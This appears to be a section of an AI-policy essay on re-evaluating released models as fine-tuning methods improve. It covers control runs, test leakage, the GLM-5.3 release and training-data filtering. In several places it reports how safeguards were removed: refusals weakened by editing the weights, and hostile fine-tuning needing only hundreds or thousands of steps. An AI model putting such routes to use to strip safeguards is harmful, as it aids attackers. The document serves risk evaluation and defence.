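The best argument against repeated assessment is that old models soon stop mattering. Checking whether last year's model has become dangerous takes weeks, and the result matters little if anyone who wants to do harm can download a better model. Evaluators have limited time, and reassessing old models leaves them less of it for new ones.

Recent figures partly support this argument. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report in *International AI Safety Report* that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed models in November 2025, and that the gap had narrowed over time. If the gap stays under a year, some open model will match today's best closed model within a year, and so be better than today's best open model.

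Even so, a claim has to hold until the newer model arrives. If an open model takes nine months to catch up with a hosted one, a developer that tests the hosted model every six months will have one retest due before then, and one that tests every three months will have two. The argument is a reason to stop testing a model eventually, but not to test it only once.

The old model may also improve faster than the argument assumes. Suppose again that a model scores 48 against a threshold of 60 and that the evaluators may have missed 4 points. A year later, a new open model scores 58 after careful fine-tuning. If new methods have added 1 point a month to the old model, its best score could be as high as 64, above both the newer model and the threshold. The newer model would certainly be ahead only if the old one had gained less than half a point a month. The developer can't know how much the old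 model gained without measuring the gain on that model or at least on a similar one.

General progress is also a poor guide to a particular danger. Tse and colleagues describe filtering hazardous material out of the initial training data as one of the most durable defences for open-weight models. If newer models were trained on filtered data and an older one wasn't, the older model could remain the better starting point for someone interested in biological weapons, even though the newer ones are better at almost everything else. The largest open models also take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, so a smaller, older model may still be the best one a less well-equipped group can use.

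Old models can also matter because developers use them to judge new ones. As the Frontier Model Forum explains, a developer can argue that a new model is safe because it is less capable than one already judged safe without safeguards. OpenAI used this kind of argument when it compared gpt-oss with o3. If a later method showed that the older model could exceed the threshold, every judgement that relied on the comparison would need to be reviewed. Developers therefore have a reason to keep retesting their reference models, even when few people still use them.

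The argument from newer models also makes it harder to notice when small increases in capability add up over successive releases, the problem that Wallace and colleagues raised. Tse and colleagues want developers to review periodically whether cumulative trends call for a different threshold. Without such a review, a developer could approve a new model because it is only slightly better than the old one, then stop testing the old one because the new one is slightly better. Nobody would then have compared either model with the threshold using current methods.

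Anthropic's policy has a partial safeguard against this. The company promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on a comparison with other models, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must explicitly approve the Risk Report. This makes the comparison harder to use as a routine excuse, though the board and the trust still need up-to-date measurements.

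A developer can reasonably stop retesting an old model once a newer one is at least as easy to obtain and run and, when tested with current fine-tuning methods, scores clearly higher in the same dangerous field than the old model plausibly could. The developer should then withdraw its claim about the old model, since nobody is checking that claim any longer.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests using the most expensive simulations to assess the risk from all available models periodically, instead of repeating them for every release. Evaluators could make repeated assessment cheaper by doing the same with fine-tuning. Every six months, they could apply the best current methods to the strongest open model in each dangerous field, and to the strongest one that can run on modest hardware. They would then need separate tests only for older models that might still do better than these, and for those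 that developers use as reference points.

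## Repeating the evaluation and acting on the result

When a retest falls due, a developer could fine-tune the old weights with the best current methods and compare the new score with the old one. But the two scores could differ for reasons that have nothing to do with better training, such as a change in the grading software. A useful repeat therefore needs a control. Calling the training method, data, settings and tools together a recipe, the procedure has four steps:

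1. Keep the original weights, tests, recipe and logs from the first evaluation.
2. Run the old recipe again on the original weights, as the control.
3. Apply the best new recipe to the same weights, within the budget that the claim assumes.
4. Score both models on the original tests and on fresh tests written to the same specification.

The developer has to plan for the first step during the original test, because parts of a recipe can become unavailable. For example, OpenAI used its hosted model o3 to insert errors into laboratory protocols for training gpt-oss. If a company withdraws such a model, nobody can generate the same data again, so the developer should store the finished data as well as the instructions for making it. It should also keep all of the fine-tuned model's answers so a later team can regrade them.

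### What each comparison isolates

In the invented example, the model scored 48 on 1 March against a threshold of 60, with an allowance of 4 points for error. Suppose the developer repeats the evaluation on 1 September and gets these results:

| Run | Original tests | Fresh tests |
|---|---|---|
| Old recipe, March | 48 | (not yet written) |
| Old recipe, September | 49 | 46 |
| New recipe, September | 57 | 54 |

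The old recipe scored 48 in March and 49 in September. The weights and training were the same, so the difference must come from a change in the test set-up or from random variation, which could explain a one-point difference on its own.

In September, the new recipe beat the old one by 8 points on the same tests with the same grading, so the improvement comes from the recipe. It also beat the old one by 8 points on the fresh tests, which were slightly harder for both models. The equal gain suggests that the new recipe did not just teach the model the answers to the original questions.

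The measured score of 57 is below the threshold of 60, but adding the 4 points for error gives 61, so the claim fails. Subtracting the one-point rise in the control would not change this, because 56 plus 4 is 60 and the claim requires a result below 60. The developer can no longer rule out that someone could reach the threshold, though it has not shown that this is possible.

More careful testing would not keep the claim valid for long. If it cut the allowance for error to 2 points, the upper estimate would be 59, leaving 1 point of room. The new recipe added 8 points in six months, or about 1.3 a month. At that rate, the room would last about three weeks. At the slower rate assumed in the original calculation, the claim would have stayed valid until November.

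Each score should be an average of several runs. If single runs vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2^2+2^2} \approx 2.8$. Averaging three runs of each recipe reduces this to about 1.6. An 8-point gain is probably real either way, but a 3-point gain from single runs could easily be luck.

When computing prices fall, the developer needs one more run to separate the effect of cheaper computing from that of the new recipe. Suppose computing now costs half as much as in March and the new recipe used the full budget at current prices. The developer can spend the same amount on the old recipe, which buys twice as much training as before. If the old recipe then scores 51, cheaper computing accounts for 2 points of the 8-point gain and the new recipe for the other 6. Both count against a claim with a dollar budget, but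 the developer can forecast prices more easily than inventions.

### How a repeat can mislead

Newer training data may contain the original test questions. The control can't reveal this, because it uses the stored data from March, but the fresh tests can. Suppose the new recipe beat the old one by 8 points on the original tests (57 to 49) but by only 2 on the fresh ones (48 to 46). Because the fresh questions could not have leaked, most of the apparent drift would probably come from memorised answers. Evaluators should check for leakage rather than assume it is present or absent. Zhang and colleagues, for example, found no clear evidence that it had inflated leading models' scores on the 2025 AIME.

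A change in grading can change the control's score. If the old recipe jumped from 48 to 53, the developer could run the current grading software on the answers stored in March. If those answers now score 53, the grading has changed. If they still score 48, the cause is in the training run or the test environment, such as a browser that finds pages published since March.

Z.ai's model card for its latest open-weight model, *GLM-5.3* (2026), gives two examples of such changes. On PostTrainBench, Z.ai used an AI agent to check for cheating because the original automatic check raised false alarms. On ExploitGym, which tests whether models can write working attacks, it adjusted the time limit to account for how fast each model generates text. Both changes may be sensible, but they make it harder to compare the scores with results from the standard set-up.

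The same card includes a case where the new recipe got more resources than the old one. GLM-5.3 and its predecessor, GLM-5.2, share a base model, and Z.ai attributes every gain to post-training. The score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit real software flaws, rose from 24.4 to 54.4. But Z.ai also scaled up the post-training, so the gain came from both better methods and greater effort, and nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed.

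A developer can avoid this problem by logging the full cost of each recipe, including data and failed trial runs, and giving the old recipe as much money as the new one. The developer should also check that the total stays within the budget stated in the claim.

The hardest result to interpret is no improvement. If the model still scores 50 with the new recipe, the recipe may not suit it, or the team may have used the recipe badly. Casper and colleagues note that tampering test results are sensitive to training settings and the choice of data. The team should therefore first try to reproduce the published gain on the model the inventors used. If the inventors reported a gain of 12 points and the team gets only 3, a score of 50 on the developer's own model is weak evidence that the recipe doesn't help. A cautious developer would add the missing 9 points to its existing 4-point allowance for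 error until the team could reproduce more of the gain. The upper estimate would then be 50 + 4 + 9 = 63, and the claim would still fail.

The training record offers another clue. If the score was still rising when the run ended, the team may just have stopped too soon.

### Repeats on released weights

It is unclear whether any institute or developer has done a full repeat, which would mean fine-tuning released weights for a dangerous field with newer methods and comparing the result with the original bound. Government institutes do test open-weight models after release. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, about three weeks after Z.ai released it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found the same model 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models in hacking. Assessments this early can't measure later drift, but they could serve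 as the baseline for a repeat.

The step from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 is the closest example of a repeated evaluation in a dangerous field. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, two months after releasing GLM-5.2. Both models have the same base model, but GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high on ExploitBench. Z.ai reported these figures itself, and did not state in the card whether it tested GLM-5.2 in the same set-up.

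Tests by Anthropic, a competitor, support part of the result. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4 of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 never succeeded. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, close to the 56 produced by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

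So hacking ability can rise quickly when a well-equipped developer retrains the same base model. An outsider who started from the finished GLM-5.2 weights, without Z.ai's training environments, might have gained much less. Even so, an upper-bound claim about GLM-5.2 that allowed for a rise of only a few points would have looked unsafe by August.

### Cheaper checks between full repeats

A full repeat requires at least two fine-tuning runs and a new set of tests. Between repeats, the developer of an open-weight model can test the strongest versions that other people have published. GLM-5.3's download page listed 3 fine-tuned versions and 37 quantised ones. Quantisation makes a model easier to run but rarely more capable, so the developer could start with the three fine-tuned versions.

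Such lists miss versions whose makers don't name the original model. Casper and colleagues describe methods for identifying which model another descends from using only the weights. If there are many candidates, the developer can screen each with a short test, as Kahana and colleagues did with about 50 questions per model.

If a public version scores 57, the developer has learned almost as much as from a full repeat, at a fraction of the cost. It has learned much less if no public version scores above 48. The lack of better published results for gpt-oss is similarly limited evidence.

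The developer can also try a new method on a small model first. A large gain there is a good reason to test the large model too. The large model is still worth testing if the gain is small, since the same training data can help a large model far more than a small one, as it did with Qwen3. Researchers have not established how well trials on small models predict gains on large ones in hacking or biology. A developer could measure this for its own models by testing the first few methods on both sizes.

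A developer responsible for many old models also has to choose which to retest. Suppose a new method has just added 8 points to a similar model, and three older models have 2, 8 and 39 points of room. The same gain would use up the room on the first two, while the third would still have room after four such gains. If the developer can retest only one of the first two, it can choose the more widely used one, since more people have a chance to find a better recipe for it.

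Download counts are a rough guide to this. Users downloaded GLM-5.3 about 410,000 times in a month, but KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) says running it requires at least 217 gigabytes, which excludes most personal computers. More attackers may be able to run a smaller related model. In another Anthropic test that Kumari describes, GLM-5.3-Flash combined two publicly known flaws into a working attack, with 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 of computing.

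Zhang and colleagues developed a sampling method for choosing which models to test when studying a whole group. With roughly 20% of the evaluation budget, and as little as 5% on some tests, it came close to the capability boundaries obtained from the full data. This could help an institute notice that boundaries are moving, but it would not replace testing a particular model near its threshold.

### When a claim fails

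The developer should first withdraw the claim and tell the people who rely on it, including anyone who used the old model as a safe reference for a new one. It should also explain how the claim failed. If the measured score is 57 with 4 points of possible error, the developer should take precautions and run further tests, while a score of 62 means the developer itself has pushed the model past the threshold.

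The developer of a hosted model can act the same day. It can stop customers from fine-tuning the model, suspend versions they have already fine-tuned, block dangerous requests or limit some functions to verified users. If it keeps offering the full model, its safety case now has to rest on these safeguards.

The developer of an open-weight model has no such controls. Tse and colleagues recommend that if a released model turns out to belong in their most dangerous category, hosting companies, users and defenders should take over the response. The developer can publish a safer replacement, but attackers have no reason to install it.

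The quickest response is to warn security teams and governments, who need to know which kind of attack has become easier and roughly how much skill and money it takes. A public description of the new recipe would also help attackers, so the developer should share those details privately and announce only that the bound no longer holds.

Hosting companies can remove the model and its most dangerous variants, or check who is using them. Developers can prepare for this in the licence. GLM-5.3's licence requires some companies that sell access to the model to pass a safety review by Z.ai, according to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI*. The requirement covers only very large businesses, those with revenue above $10 billion according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. Removal makes a model harder to find but doesn't delete existing copies. Tse and colleagues say that restrictions on use often disappear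 when someone uploads a modified version, and Casper and colleagues report that hosting platforms struggle to find models that break their rules.

The remaining option is to strengthen society's defences. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) calls for screening DNA orders and repairing vulnerable software faster, on the grounds that prevention alone cannot be relied on after a model is released. The released model can sometimes help with the repairs. Z.ai claims that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026).

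Such defences take time, which is a reason to repeat the evaluation before the claim fails by a wide margin. In the example, the best measured score is 3 points below the threshold. At 1.3 points a month, it would reach the threshold in about ten weeks, though given the allowance for error, an outsider might have reached it already. Ten weeks may be enough to repair a few important programs, but it is very little time to set up screening of DNA orders. Developers therefore need to do more while they still control the weights.

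### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners and withheld the weights. According to Axios, Z.ai said the model had become so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company needed about two weeks to test and strengthen the controls. Z.ai released the weights in late August.

Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen quoted Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who believed that no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. (Concordia later published its framework for open-weight models jointly with Z.ai, so it is not a neutral observer.)

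The delay gave defenders a short head start, but there is little evidence that it made the released weights safer. The protections Z.ai publicly described included screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks. Users who run the weights on their own machines can leave out the screening and monitoring. The trained refusals come with the weights, but Anthropic weakened them by editing the weights, and the model could still perform most of its normal tasks. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model after release.

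Outsiders also can't judge the tests Z.ai ran during the delay. Tse and colleagues state that Z.ai completed its safety evaluations first, but they cite only the announcement of 14 August, when the weights were still private. The model card gives hacking scores but no results from the safety evaluations.

Two weeks is also too short to learn much about drift. With a longer delay, a developer could study outsiders' attempts as well as its own. Casper and colleagues discuss offering a fine-tuning service as one stage before open release. They expect that the developer would usually not restrict the training data, because it wants to see how people might misuse the open model. The developer would then have evidence of what outsiders can do, instead of relying on its red team's guesses. The most careful attackers might still reveal nothing, since they could wait for the weights to be released.

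Casper and colleagues also consider ways to give people partial access to a model, such as keeping some of its layers on the developer's server or locking the weights to approved hardware. Keeping layers on a server slows the model down because of the added communication, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers. Hardware locks need specialised equipment that smaller developers may not be able to afford.

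### Filtering training data to slow drift

A developer can also act earlier, by removing dangerous material from the training data before the initial training. The model may then never learn that material, and a later fine-tuning method would have nothing to bring out. An attacker would have to teach the model the missing knowledge, which takes more data and training. In the inequality, filtering should lower the measured score $M$ and slow the drift $D(t)$ that comes from better ways of using what a model already knows.

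Casper and colleagues compare how many steps of hostile fine-tuning different protections can withstand, where a step is one update of the weights. For safeguards added after the initial training, the best result they report that independent attackers have confirmed is several hundred steps. Models trained on filtered data have resisted thousands of steps. Tse and colleagues report that filtering causes no loss of performance on unrelated tasks. One filtering method used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, though it removed many harmless documents.

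Bengio and colleagues likewise call careful selection of training data the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release. These sources are not fully independent. Casper was a lead writer of the Singapore document. He and Kyle O'Brien, who co-wrote the review of open-weight models, both worked on one of the main filtering studies.

Withstanding thousands of fine-tuning steps may be a weak defence. Casper and colleagues point out that those steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, which is negligible for an attacker with a million-dollar budget. The main obstacle would have to be finding good specialist data, and researchers don't yet know how much of an obstacle that is. It may also shrink as people publish more data and models get better at writing it.

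Filtering also does little to stop a model from using information that someone gives it. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model that knew nothing about biological threats could still answer questions about them when the prompt included a textbook or scientific paper with the answer. Giving a filtered model a web browser might therefore restore much of what the filter removed. The filtered model might search less well than an unfiltered one, since human experts search their own fields better than novices do. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

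The benefit also varies by field. Filtering seems to work best when a developer removes a whole scientific domain, and less well for narrow topics or for habits such as refusing harmful requests. Hacking is particularly hard to filter because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. Filtering can fail even in biology, as it apparently did with gpt-oss. Researchers also don't know how often a model can work out dangerous knowledge from harmless texts.

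A developer that relies on filtering should therefore try to defeat it in the first evaluation and every repeat. One run should fine-tune the model on the best specialist data an outsider could collect, and another should give it a browser and relevant documents. The developer could also train two small models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered, and apply each new fine-tuning method to both. If the filtered model gains 2 points and the other gains 8, the filter is slowing drift in that field. If both gain 8, the developer has no reason to give its claim about the filtered model a later expiry date.
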